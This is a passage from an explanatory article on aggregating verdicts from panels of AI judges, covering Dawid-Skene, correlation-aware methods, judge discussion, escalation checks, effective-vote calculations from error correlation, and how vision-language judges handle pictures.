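Often nobody has labelled enough outputs to measure those rates. In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a method that estimates them from the votes alone. For pass/fail verdicts, it works like this:

1. Guess the true labels. The usual first guess is the share of judges that passed each output, so the example picture starts with a 60% chance of being good.
2. Treat the guesses as if they were correct, and estimate how often each judge passes good outputs and how often it passes bad ones. An output with a 60% chance of being good counts as 0.6 of a good output and 0.4 of a bad one. The average of the guesses gives the overall share of good outputs.
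3. Use these rates to revise the chance that each output is good.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Step 3 is an application of Bayes' rule. If π is the share of good outputs, and G and B are the probabilities of the observed votes for a good and a bad output, then

P(good | votes) = πG / (πG + (1 − π)B)

Suppose that half the pictures are good and every judge passes 90% of good ones. The three judges that passed the example picture also pass 60% of bad pictures, while the two that failed it pass 20%. Then G = 0.9³ × 0.1² = 0.0073 and B = 0.6³ × 0.8² = 0.138. The chance that the picture is good falls from 60% to 5%, and step 2 uses the new figure to re-estimate the judges.

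Step 3 multiplies the probabilities together, which is valid only if the judges' errors are independent once the true label is fixed. If several judges share a bias, their agreement pulls the first guess toward their answer, so step 2 rates them as accurate. Their votes then gain weight, and repeating the steps can make the mistake worse.

*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) compared Dawid-Skene with simpler rules on six sets of text judgments, using panels of 11 to 20 small models. The table gives the share of verdicts that matched the datasets' labels. The last two columns are for two versions of the paper's own method, also called CARE, which is designed to account for bias the judges share.

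| Task | Majority | Mean | Dawid-Skene | CARE-SVD | CARE-Tensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 0.691 | 0.690 | 0.735 | 0.778 | 0.749 |
| Chatbot replies (Chatbot Arena) | 0.517 | 0.551 | 0.546 | 0.580 | 0.564 |
| Better of two replies (PKU) | 0.701 | 0.726 | 0.551 | 0.691 | 0.779 |
| Safer of two replies (PKU) | 0.698 | 0.717 | 0.548 | 0.690 | 0.731 |
| Forum answers (SHP) | 0.626 | 0.634 | 0.612 | 0.543 | 0.695 |
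| Summaries | 0.600 | 0.683 | 0.705 | 0.695 | 0.814 |

Dawid-Skene beat majority vote by about 10 percentage points on summaries but lost to it by 15 points on each PKU task. Someone without labels could not have known whether to expect a gain or a loss. A few hundred labelled outputs would be enough to detect a 15-point loss, so it is sensible to test the method on a labelled sample before relying on it.

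### Discounting judges that move together

If the two judges that gave the example picture a 4 always vote alike, their two votes contain only as much information as one, so the three-to-two majority is really a tie. Correlation-aware methods use past votes to estimate how correlated the judges' votes are, then adjust for it.

CARE assumes that a score reflects both the quality of the output and hidden influences that affect several judges at once, such as a liking for long answers. The version for numerical scores, CARE-SVD, has four steps:

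1. Measure how each pair of judges' scores vary together, after allowing for the other judges. The result is a matrix, Θ, the inverse of the scores' covariance matrix.
2. Split the matrix into two parts, Θ = S − L. S contains a few direct ties between particular judges, and L contains a small number of hidden factors that affect many judges.
3. Decide which hidden factor is quality. By default, CARE picks the strongest one.
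4. Combine the scores, giving each judge a weight that depends on how closely it follows the quality factor.

CARE-Tensor, the version for categories and preferences, sorts the judges into three groups whose errors are roughly independent of one another. It then uses the way the three groups' verdicts vary together to infer how each group judges good and bad outputs.

CARE-Tensor beat both majority vote and the mean on all six tasks in the table, while CARE-SVD did worse than majority vote on three of them. On six other datasets, where the judges gave numerical scores, CARE-SVD had the lowest average error of any method tested. Its error was between 5% and 33% lower than the error from averaging the judges' scores. Zhao, Shin and colleagues highlight a 26.8% reduction compared with majority vote, but majority vote is a poor way to combine numerical scores.

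Step 3 is the weak point. If the judges agree more strongly about length than about correctness, the strongest factor is length, and CARE will give the most weight to the judges whose scores depend most on length. A small set of human-rated outputs can show which factor is quality, and Zhao, Shin and colleagues suggest using one when the default is in doubt. The factors are also useful for finding biases. In a set of conference peer reviews, one of the factors that CARE did not identify as quality had a correlation of 0.49 with review length.

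Amazon Science's *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?* uses an Ising model, a statistical model of how yes-or-no variables depend on one another in pairs. It estimates how reliable each judge is and how much each pair tends to agree. Like Dawid-Skene, it alternates between guessing the labels and re-estimating these values, and it needs no human labels. In the simpler version, a pair's tendency to agree is the same for good and bad outputs. This version still produces a weighted vote, but gives less weight to judges that duplicate others.

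The more flexible version lets the pattern of agreement depend on the true label. In *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, Balasubramanian gives an example of three judges, two of which tend to agree on bad outputs and disagree on good ones. If those two both vote to pass an output, a majority vote passes it, even though their agreement is a sign that the output is bad.

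With ten judges on three text tasks, the best Ising results and the two voting rules had these accuracies:

| Task | Ising model | Weighted vote | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance of a retrieved passage | 0.912 | 0.820 | 0.804 |
| Toxicity | 0.792 | 0.694 | 0.695 |
| Quality of summaries | 0.806 | 0.737 | 0.561 |

These gains of 7 to 10 percentage points over the weighted vote are large, but Amazon Science notes that they appeared only with enough judges and enough graded items to estimate the relationships between judges. A panel of three has only three pairs of judges, and its votes give much less evidence about which agreements are suspicious. No weighting can recover a fault that every judge missed, and *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* concludes that the bottleneck is the correlation between judges, not the method of combining their votes.

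### Letting the judges discuss

Instead of working separately, the judges could read one another's reasons and revise their verdicts. If only one judge notices the fourth cup behind the other three, it can tell the rest where to look, whereas in a vote it would lose. But the others may also follow a confident judge that is wrong. This happened in Liu and Zhang's video panels, where GPT-4o became less accurate after reading weaker models' reviews.

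Wei, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, studied discussion on a larger scale. They had up to eight models from different families review 1,404 papers submitted to six machine-learning conferences between 2021 and 2025. The models followed the stages of a real conference: separate reviews, the authors' reply, discussion among the reviewers, and a final decision. At each stage, the researchers compared the models with the people who had originally handled the papers.

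Each model's scores agreed with a human reviewer's about as closely as another human's did. But eight models together scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3 human reviewers, and their errors were two to four times as correlated as people's. All their reviews combined missed 33 to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised.

Discussion did not correct these shared errors. After the models read one another's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but no closer to the human ratings, according to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026), a news report on the study. Human reviewers also converge. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (2026) cites an analysis of reviews that the paper's authors had replied to. Reviewers who had scored a paper below its average raised their score in 62.8% of cases, while those who had scored it above the average did so in 20.2%.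 Convergence alone therefore doesn't show whether a discussion went well or badly.

Shared errors also affected the final decisions. Nine models each decided whether to accept the papers. All nine contradicted the conference's decision on 11.2% of papers when they read reviews by other models, and on 5.8% when they read the original human reviews. Some of that difference is expected because the conference based its decisions on those human reviews. Conference decisions are also an imperfect measure of a paper's quality, and the count of missed weaknesses did not account for faults that only the models had found. But none of this explains why the models' errors were so much more alike than people's.

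Wei and colleagues tried six remedies, including a more varied set of models, pointing out missed weaknesses and discouraging conformity. None both restored the judges' independence and improved the panel's scores. The researchers still consider the reviews useful for raising concerns that a person can then check.

Some studies do report benefits from discussion, including two that Ullah and Serwadda describe. In ChatEval, models with different roles debate the quality of a text, and their verdicts agreed with people's more closely than a single judge's did. CourtEval assigns the roles of grader, critic and defender to improve the grading of summaries and dialogue. But a comparison with a single judge can't separate the effect of discussion from that of having more judges. Language Model Council also did better than any single judge, even though its models only voted. To show that discussion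 helps, a study would have to compare it with a vote among the same judges working separately.

The safest arrangement is to record each judge's verdict before any discussion. If the judges then discuss, they can share evidence that others can check, such as the position of the hidden cup, without seeing one another's scores. The developer can compare the verdicts from before and after with human labels and keep the discussion only if it helps. Giving each judge a different aspect to grade, as some speech panels do, can also limit conformity.

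### Sending cases for a further check

A panel can send some cases, most obviously the doubtful ones, to a stronger judge, a person, or a grounded check, in which the judges receive trusted evidence about the answer. For example, scores of 5, 4, 4, 2 and 1 for a picture suggest that it needs another look.

Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, tested this idea with a single cheap judge instead of a panel. The judge, JEV, returns a probability for each possible verdict and no explanation. They accepted its verdict when its confidence was high and otherwise asked GPT-6 Astra, which costs 277 times as much per judgment. On 1,610 pairs of text answers, they sent 31% to GPT-6. The combination was 0.9 percentage points more accurate than GPT-6 alone and cost 41% as much. On two harder sets of questions, it matched GPT-6's accuracy, but they sent 74% of the pairs to GPT-6 and saved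 only a quarter of the cost.

The confidence threshold needs to be set using labelled examples of the same task. Li, Miao and colleagues found that about 100 examples were enough if the threshold was set cautiously, which cut the risk of losing more than two points of accuracy from about 45% to about 5%. Confidence was a poorer guide to whether a verdict was right when the wrong answer was more elaborately written. When the judges assessed long prose without a reference, every model tested was confident, but its accuracy was close to chance.

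Disagreement within a panel also can't reveal a mistake that all the judges make. *JuryProbe* (Zhou and Lin, 2026) presents a check for panels that may be making such mistakes. Three judges, small models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, decided whether short factual claims were true. The researchers built two sets of claims, altering a number in true claims for one set and a name for the other. Each set had 300 true and 300 altered claims, half for testing the panel and half for measuring the results.

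The test checks whether the judges tend to accept the same altered claims. It compares how often all three accept a claim with the rate expected if their errors were independent, which is the product of their individual error rates. Among altered numbers that GPT-4o could detect, all three judges accepted 15.9%, about three times the expected rate. For altered names, the figure was 3.1%, which was 18 times the expected rate. A panel counts as high-risk if the ratio of the actual rate to the expected rate is above 1.5, the average correlation between the judges' errors is above 0.15, and a statistical test indicates that chance is an unlikely explanation.

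If the panel is high-risk, every claim that a majority accepts goes back to the same three judges, this time with a trusted reference. Claims that the majority rejects stay rejected. The results for altered numbers, averaged over ten random divisions of the data, were:

| Method | Altered claims accepted | True claims accepted | References needed for 300 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 42.7% | 58.1% | 0 |
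| Check only disagreements | 20.1% | 76.2% | 140 |
| JuryProbe | 0% | 58.1% | 151 |
| Check everything | 0% | 100% | 300 |

For altered names, JuryProbe cut false acceptances from 11.9% to zero, while checking only the claims the judges disagreed on left 3.5%. The majority had also wrongly rejected about 40% of true claims, and JuryProbe could not correct these errors because it did not recheck rejected claims. Checking every claim was better on both counts here, so JuryProbe makes sense only if references are too expensive to obtain for every claim.

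The improvement came entirely from checking accepted claims against references. The test only determines whether to switch that check on, and in both experiments it did so every time. It left the check off for a set of self-contradictory claims, which the panel rarely accepted. Leaving it off avoided looking up references for about 28% of those claims and raised false acceptances by only 0.4 percentage points. Zhou and Lin warn that a panel that passes the test can later fail on a new kind of error, so the test needs repeating with fresh labelled examples.

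A panel of much bigger models still accepted 44 of 190 false scientific claims by majority and 21 unanimously. When its judges received the abstract of the relevant paper, the number accepted fell to 2. When the smaller panel was given a simple search tool that often failed to find the right passage, its acceptance of false scientific claims fell from 21.1% to 2.1%, but its acceptance of true ones also fell, from 59.5% to 32.6%.

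These experiments involved only text. For a generated picture, the further check could be an object detector's count of the cups or a person's verdict. If there is no budget to check every accepted picture, checking a random sample of the unanimous passes still gives a rough idea of how often the judges are all wrong. If 5% of those passes are wrong, a person who checks 60 of them has about a 95% chance of finding at least one mistake.

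## Measuring how many independent opinions a panel holds

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet worked out when a majority is more reliable than its members. His jury theorem concerns voters who choose independently between two answers, one of them right. If each voter is right more than half the time, the majority's accuracy rises toward 100% as the jury grows. If each voter is right less than half the time, it falls toward zero.

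Suppose five independent judges are each right about 70% of pictures. The majority is right if three, four or five of them are:

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.837

The panel is therefore right about 84% of the time. Nine such judges would reach 90%, and twenty-five would reach 98%. In practice the gains are smaller because real judges make many of the same mistakes, so a developer can't get arbitrarily high accuracy just by adding mediocre judges.

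### Error correlation and effective votes

To measure the overlap between two judges, mark each of their verdicts 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. Their error correlation is the ordinary correlation between the two columns of ones and zeros, which statisticians call the phi coefficient. If the judges are wrong with probabilities e₁ and e₂, and both are wrong with probability e₁₂, then

φ = (e₁₂ − e₁e₂) / √(e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂))

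Suppose two judges are each wrong on 30 of 100 pictures. If their errors were independent, we would expect both to be wrong on 9 pictures. If both are wrong on 17, the correlation between their errors, φ, is (0.17 − 0.09) / 0.21, or 0.38. φ is 0 when the errors are independent and 1 when the judges are always wrong on the same pictures.

The number of effective votes is the number of independent judges that would carry as much information as the actual panel. The formula comes from survey statistics, where people in the same street tend to answer alike, so interviewing all of them adds less than it seems to. If k judges have the same error rate and a mean error correlation of φ̄, the variance of their average error is (1 + (k − 1)φ̄) / k times that of one judge. For n independent judges it would be 1/n times. Setting the two equal gives

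n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ̄)

Nine judges with a mean correlation of 0.391 hold 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes. At the same correlation, other panels would hold:

| Judges | 2 | 3 | 5 | 9 | 20 | 100 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective votes | 1.44 | 1.68 | 1.95 | 2.18 | 2.37 | 2.52 | 2.56 |

A panel of these judges can provide at most 1/φ̄ independent votes, about 2.6 here. An unlimited number of similar judges would add only about 0.6 of a vote to a panel of five.

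### Nine judges from seven developers

The 0.391 figure comes from Guneet Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, which tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, two Llama 4 models, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. In the main task, the judge read two sentences and decided whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Kohli took 1,000 items from each of two datasets for this task, MNLI and SNLI, and another 1,000 from AlphaNLI, where the judge picks the better of two explanations. Each item had labels from 100 people, and Kohli treated the most common label as the right answer. A fourth test, RewardBench, asked which of two chatbot replies was better.

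Kohli also estimated how well the same judges would do if they erred independently, by measuring how often each judge mistook one answer for another and then simulating independent votes at those rates. Kohli measured the rates separately for items on which people disagreed a little, moderately and a lot.

| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
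| Accuracy of the panel | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Accuracy of the best judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Simulated independent panel | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

The panel fell 7 to 22 percentage points short of the simulated panel. It beat its best member only on MNLI, by two items in a thousand. The vote tied on 11 MNLI items, and Kohli had to break those ties arbitrarily.

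All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the MNLI items, while independent errors would have produced less than one such item. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9.1% of the time, rather than the 0.02% expected from independent errors. A developer who releases unanimous verdicts without checking them could therefore be accepting one mistake in eleven. Unanimity was still informative, since the majority was right on 90.9% of unanimous items and only 63.1% of the others.

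Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels and adding randomness to the judges' answers all left the MNLI count between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered the count to 1.94 and the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

Choosing judges from different companies made their errors only slightly less correlated. The error correlation was about 0.44 for pairs from the same company and averaged 0.39 for pairs from different companies. The three most correlated pairs were all from different companies, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini and Llama 4 Scout had a correlation of only 0.16. Dropping Gemini raised the panel's accuracy by 1.3 points, and dropping any one of five other judges also raised it. Choosing judges from different companies is a reasonable first step towards finding ones that err differently, but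 their errors still need to be compared.

Kohli tried combining the votes with the Dawid-Skene method and weighting them by accuracy, but neither closed more than 11% of the gap to the simulated panel on any dataset. A method that used the correlations closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but lowered accuracy on AlphaNLI by 2.5 points. Kohli expected CARE to face the same limit but tested neither it nor the Ising models, so the 11% figure doesn't contradict those methods' larger gains on other tasks.

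### How far the result carries

These were all text classification tasks, and several of the models, including GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini from 2024, were already old when the paper appeared in May 2026. The figure of 2.18 may not hold for panels that grade images.

The choice of items also matters, because a third of them were the ones on which people disagreed most. Of the 51 MNLI items that every judge got wrong, 36 came from that third. On average, about 35% of the people had given the panel's wrong answer, so some of these "errors" are defensible readings of an ambiguous sentence. But ambiguity can't be the whole explanation, because on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges still amounted to only 2.67 effective votes.

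Kohli applied the same formula to simulated groups of ten people, drawing each person's labels independently from those that real people had given. These groups held 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes. They fell short of ten because some items are harder than others, even though no simulated person influenced another. A fair target for nine models on these items is therefore around four to six votes, and the models reached about half of that.

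Earlier evidence suggests that models beyond these nine have the same problem. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On some benchmarks, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies, so replacing old judges with better ones may not make a panel more independent.

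### Thirty-two newer judges

A larger panel of newer models did no better on this measure. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) reused MNLI, SNLI and AlphaNLI to test 32 models from ten companies, including GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. By the formula above, the panel had 1.97, 2.23 and 2.00 effective votes on the three datasets, respectively.

They argue that such a count depends on what the panel is for. Marking each verdict right or wrong suits a panel that must find one correct answer. Someone else may want the panel's votes to divide as people's opinions do. Suppose 60% of people say that one sentence follows from another, 30% say neither and 10% say it contradicts it. A few people chosen at random would not reproduce that split exactly. The expected squared error for m people is

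(1 − 0.6² − 0.3² − 0.1²) / m = 0.54 / m

A panel that unanimously picks the most popular answer has a squared error of 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.26. On this item, the panel is equivalent to about two people (0.54 / 0.26), whether it has 3 judges or 32.

Li, Yu and Li also measured how varied the judges' departures from the human split were, and expressed this as the number of randomly chosen people whose departures would be equally varied. They repeated all three measurements on a set of online comments, which a slightly different group of 32 models judged for toxicity.

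| What the count measures | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors against one right answer | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| Closeness to the human split | 2.3 | 3.8 | 3.4 | 1.5 |
| Variety of departures from it | 4.2 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 2.8 |

The same MNLI verdicts count as two votes or four, depending on the measure. The variety count is highest partly because it ignores how large the departures are. A judge that is badly wrong in an unusual way makes a panel more varied, but it can also pull the panel's votes further from people's. Anyone who reports a panel's effective size should therefore name the measure they used.

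Adding more judges of the same kind would barely increase the panel's effective size. Measured by closeness to the human split, the 32 judges already had 94 to 96% of the effective size of an unlimited panel.

Changing the panel's members helped more. Li, Yu and Li started with the five or seven individually most accurate models, then tried every way of replacing one or two of them with others from the pool. In all eight cases (four datasets, two panel sizes), at least one replacement improved both the panel's accuracy and its variety. The swaps they selected for variety raised it by 25 to 56% and accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points.

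The added models were often among the weakest. On SNLI, the selected seven-judge panel dropped Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most accurate model at 85.3%, and added DeepSeek V3.2, the least accurate at 71.2%. Claude Haiku 4.5 also replaced Qwen3.8-max. The panel's accuracy rose from 85.9% to 87.0% even without two of the strong models, because the strong models had been making the same mistakes.

That doesn't contradict the warning about weak members in "Choosing the judges", because even DeepSeek V3.2 was right nearly three-quarters of the time, and five strong judges remained to outvote it. The accuracy gains may also be partly luck, since Li, Yu and Li picked each panel from thousands and scored it on the same items they used to pick it. Luck probably doesn't explain the result for the seven-judge SNLI panel, where about two-thirds of the possible swaps improved both measures, but only 85 of 3,645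 did for the five-judge MNLI panel. When they repeated the search on the full datasets with six of the models replaced, the accuracy gains shrank to between 0.03 and 0.26 points.

### Does the panel beat its best member?

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested this in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* on nine sets of human-graded text, including chemistry answers, chatbots' health advice and essays by people learning English. Their panel took the median grade of GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, or the majority verdict on yes-or-no criteria. They compared the panel with the most accurate single judge among those three models and JEV, the cheap judge that returns probabilities without an explanation.

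The median panel tied with the best judge on one set and trailed it on the rest, by as much as 12.8 percentage points on the essays. The deficit was statistically clear on three sets. Rao and Callison-Burch also tried adding a fourth judge, asking for more reasoning, having the models grade all the criteria at once, and switching to the makers' more expensive models. None of these changes made a panel clearly better than its best member. The closest was a four-judge panel grading dialogue replies, whose advantage had a 95% interval from 0.0 to 5.9 points. The comparison somewhat favours the single judge, because Rao and Callison-Burch chose the best judge using the same items on which they compared it with the panel.

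JEV works quite differently from the other three judges, but it made many of the same mistakes. On JEV's 84 most confident errors, the others gave the same wrong answer in 96% of their verdicts. If the judges' errors were independent, that figure would have been about 50%.

The judges' errors on the essays may be correlated partly because the instructions they all share left out conventions that the human raters followed. The raters put 36% of their grades in the top two levels, while none of these judges put more than about 4% there. Rao and Callison-Burch treat the missing conventions as a tentative explanation. If it is right, a developer could reduce the correlation by adding graded examples.

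Another cheap judge, Perplexity's Decider, didn't have this problem. It matched the human grade on 51% of the essay criteria, compared with about 17% for the median panel. Nobody has explained why. In a vote, the other judges would have outvoted Decider, even though it was right most often.

### A panel that beat every member

*SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) reported a more favourable result with a panel that was no more independent. The judges read synthetic product descriptions and decided whether the text supported a stated attribute, contradicted it or left it open. For a laptop stand with a "silver finish", the colour silver is correct, black is incorrect, and a weight of 1.2 kg is unknown. Seven models with three prompts each gave 21 judge configurations, all of which checked 12,726 products in four languages.

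The mean error correlation was 0.36, so the 21 configurations were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. Yet their majority vote was right 95.2% of the time, compared with 92.1% for the best single configuration. Varying the model helped more than varying the prompt. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 between configurations of the same model and 0.34 between configurations of different models. Three models with one prompt each averaged 91.8% accuracy, compared with 89.9% for one model with three prompts.

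The labels overstate the panel's accuracy, however. The program that generated each description also assigned it a label, and if the majority of judges agreed with that label, Scarinci and colleagues accepted it without human review. This covered 88.9% of the products, so the panel was counted as right on all of them. An expert later checked 400 of the accepted labels and rejected 12. Allowing for the mix of unanimous and split votes, about 2% of all the labels are probably wrong in the panel's favour. Correcting them would lower the panel's accuracy to about 93%. The best configuration's score could rise or fall by two points, depending on how often it had made the same mistakes, so the panel's real lead could be three points or could disappear. The same labels also hide errors that most judges share, so the number of effective votes is probably below 2.6.

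### Why the findings differ

Comparing a panel with its average member, as well as its best one, makes the studies look much more alike:

| Test | Average judge | Best judge | Panel | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 judges, MNLI | 67.5% | 71.8% | 72.0% | 2.2 |
| 32 judges, MNLI | 66.0% | 72.0% | 68.6% | 2.0 |
| 32 judges, SNLI | 81.2% | 85.3% | 86.5% | 2.2 |
| 32 judges, AlphaNLI | 90.6% | 93.5% | 93.0% | 2.0 |
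| 21 configurations, products | 88.0% | 92.1% | 95.2% | 2.6 |

In every row the panel beats its average judge, by 2 to 7 points. It beats its best judge in only some rows, and the number of effective votes doesn't predict which. The formula for effective votes uses only the average overlap between pairs of judges, while a majority vote fails when more than half the panel is wrong at once.

Two hypothetical panels of nine judges show how much this can matter. In both, each judge grades about 70% of pictures correctly and the errors of any two judges have a correlation of 0.38, so both panels have 2.2 effective votes.

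One panel grades a mixture of easy and misleading pictures. Each judge is right 90% of the time on the easy pictures, which make up two-thirds of the set, and 30% of the time on the misleading ones. Within each type of picture, the judges' errors are independent. The majority vote is right on almost all the easy pictures and about 10% of the misleading ones, or 70% overall. A single judge is also right 70% of the time, and adding more judges would slowly make the majority vote less accurate.

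The other panel grades no misleading pictures. On 38% of the pictures, all nine judges happen to give the same verdict, which is right 70% of the time. On the rest, they err independently. Across all the pictures, this panel's majority verdict is right 82% of the time.

Many of the MNLI items were ambiguous and led most judges to the same wrong answer, as the misleading pictures did. In *SynthAVE* the answer usually depended on something a short text plainly stated, so the majority was more likely to be right even when one judge made a mistake. This and the flattering labels probably explain part of the difference between the studies.

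A panel also protects against picking a bad judge, as it did for Verga and colleagues, because it is hard to know in advance which judge will be best. In Li, Yu and Li's study, Grok 4.6 was the least accurate of the 32 models on MNLI and the most accurate on AlphaNLI. On Kohli's MNLI items, the two best judges were 1.7 points apart. With 200 labelled items, the standard error of that difference would be about 3.5 points, so a developer could easily pick the wrong one. If a developer has enough labels to show that one judge is well ahead, that judge alone may be cheaper and more accurate than a panel.

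### Disagreement is not always error

Unreliable labels can make judges' errors look more correlated than they are. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) had three low-cost judges compare pairs of replies on which one user had already voted. All three disagreed with the user in 15.8% of comparisons, against 3.5% if their disagreements had been independent. The gap may partly reflect users' individual tastes, because every competent judge will disagree with a user who picked the reply that most readers would consider worse. When the paper combined many votes to compare whole systems, which averages out those tastes, the judges shared only one wrong conclusion in 23 comparisons.

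A small number of wrong labels can create a large correlation between judges' measured errors. Suppose two judges choose between two answers, are each right 90% of the time and make independent errors. If 5% of the human labels are wrong, the judges' measured error correlation is 0.25, and nine such judges would appear to hold three effective votes. If 20% of the labels are wrong, the measured correlation is 0.53.

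Disagreement doesn't show that a panel has failed either. *SynthAVE* combined judges that often disagreed into an accurate majority. Judges can also see the same qualities in an output and value them differently. *JudgeProfile* (2026) compared the preferences of 21 judges with their opinions on particular attributes of the replies. Two judges chose different winners about 14.5% of the time even when they did not conflict on any attribute about which both gave a stable opinion, compared with 21.8% when they did. When judges split over which of two good pictures is better, the split may accurately reflect that the answer depends on taste.

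### Computing effective votes for a panel

The calculation needs only the judges' separate verdicts and a set of human labels:

1. Collect outputs of the kind that the panel will grade, including difficult ones, and have several people label each. Set aside outputs on which people have no clear majority, and report them separately.
2. Run every judge on every output with the prompt it will use in practice, and save the verdicts before any discussion or voting.
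3. Mark each verdict 1 if it differs from the human label and 0 if it matches. For scores from 1 to 5, a simple rule is to mark a score wrong if it falls on the other side of the pass mark from the human score.
4. Calculate φ for every pair of judges and take the average. If three judges have correlations of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.2, the average is 0.3. A judge with no errors has no defined correlation, so the sample needs harder outputs.
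5. Put the average into the formula. Here it gives 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.3), or about 1.9 effective votes.
6. Draw a new sample of the same size from the labelled outputs, with repeats allowed, and recalculate. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results give an interval for the estimate.
7. Repeat the calculation separately for good and bad outputs. Judges may reject different good pictures but pass the same bad ones, and the overall average would hide this.
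8. Remove each judge in turn and recalculate both the effective votes and the majority's accuracy. Try replacing one member of the most correlated pair, and confirm any improvement on labelled outputs that played no part in the choice.

Kohli suggests treating a panel's results with caution if the panel has fewer than half as many effective votes as judges. This rule is much stricter for large panels. Three judges pass if their mean correlation is below 0.5, but nine pass only if it is below 0.125. At a correlation of 0.39, a panel of nine fails with 2.2 effective votes, even though a panel of three passes with 1.7. Comparing a panel's accuracy with that of its best member is a better way to decide whether to keep the panel.

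In Kohli's data, the estimate settled at about 200 to 300 labelled items, and its interval was considerably narrower by 500. Those judges were wrong about a third of the time. More accurate judges make fewer errors to compare, so the estimate needs a larger sample. On RewardBench, where the panel was right 92.7% of the time, the interval from 1,000 items was about one and a half times as wide as on MNLI. Matching the MNLI precision would take roughly 2,400 items.

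## Putting questions about pictures and video to a panel

The service that runs a vision-language model usually shrinks large pictures before the model receives them. A vision encoder, which is a neural network, then cuts the picture into square patches, often 14 or 16 pixels wide, and turns each patch into a list of numbers. The language model processes these lists together with the words of the question.

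A picture can lose detail when the service shrinks it. If the width drops from 2,048 pixels to 512, letters 24 pixels high become 6 pixels high, and two lines of text can fit inside one patch. If the visible part of the hidden fourth cup was 40 pixels wide, it is now 10 pixels wide and shares its patches with the red cup in front of it, so the numbers for those patches may hardly differ from those for a single cup. Counting objects and judging their layout are also difficult because patches don't correspond to objects. One cup covers many patches, and the model has to work out which ones belong together and where the cup is relative to everything else.

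*Search Beyond What Can Be Taught* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.87 between the grades that Gemini 3 Flash and people gave to 500 generated pictures. The grades agreed most closely when the usual fault was a missing object or an obvious missing attribute, and less closely when they depended on exact letter shapes and fine layout. Judges can still compare generators on text if there are enough pictures. In *VISTA-Bench* (2026), two judges graded 440 pictures in which four models had translated the text. Both ranked the models in the same order as people did, although their average scores were about 1.8 points too high.

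A simple precaution is to send each judge the whole picture and full-size crops of the important parts, such as a label or a crowded corner, because enlarging a picture after the service has shrunk it does not restore the detail.

### Choosing the form of the question

The simplest approach is to ask each judge for one overall score. Each judge then decides what matters, so two judges can both give a picture 7 out of 10 for unrelated reasons.

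Scoring each criterion separately shows differences that an overall score can hide. *VIF-Bench* (Oshima, Yoshimura and colleagues, 2026) gave image generators pictures of people and objects to include, plus visual instructions such as boxes for the layout and arrows for the direction of the light. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each scored the results out of 10 on six criteria, and their scores were averaged. GPT-Image-1.5 got 4.57 for following the visual instructions and 9.39 for keeping the boxes and arrows out of the finished picture. Nano Banana Pro followed the instructions better (5.67) but more often left the boxes and arrows in the picture (6.27). On 168 pictures, the average of the six scores correlated with people's at 0.78 for GPT-5 and 0.74 for Gemini, compared with 0.80 between people.

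A checklist goes further by replacing the scores with yes-or-no questions. Whether this helps depends on the judge. Pu and colleagues tried all three forms on generated pictures, video and sound, and measured the correlation between the judges' scores and people's:

| Judge | Overall score | Written criteria | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.404 | 0.459 | 0.585 |
| GPT-4o | 0.476 | 0.415 | 0.366 |
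| Average of five judges | 0.556 | 0.556 | 0.600 |

The checklist made Gemini much better and GPT-4o worse. Gemini 1.5 Pro had drafted the checklists, and Google had made all five judges except GPT-4o, so the questions may have suited Google's models. These models are old, but the result is a reason to test a checklist on every member of a panel, not only on the model that wrote it. The panel's average score was slightly better than Gemini's with the checklist, but its majority vote on pairs matched people's choice 59% of the time, compared with 64% for Gemini alone.

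Comparing two pictures usually gives more accurate verdicts than scoring them separately (see the first section), but it doesn't show whether either picture meets the request. A reference picture is most useful for judging whether two pictures show the same thing, as it was for the judge in *Agentic Image Generation in the Wild*. If the reference shows only one of many good answers, the prompt should tell the judge not to mark pictures down for differing from it.

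### A checklist for the three red cups

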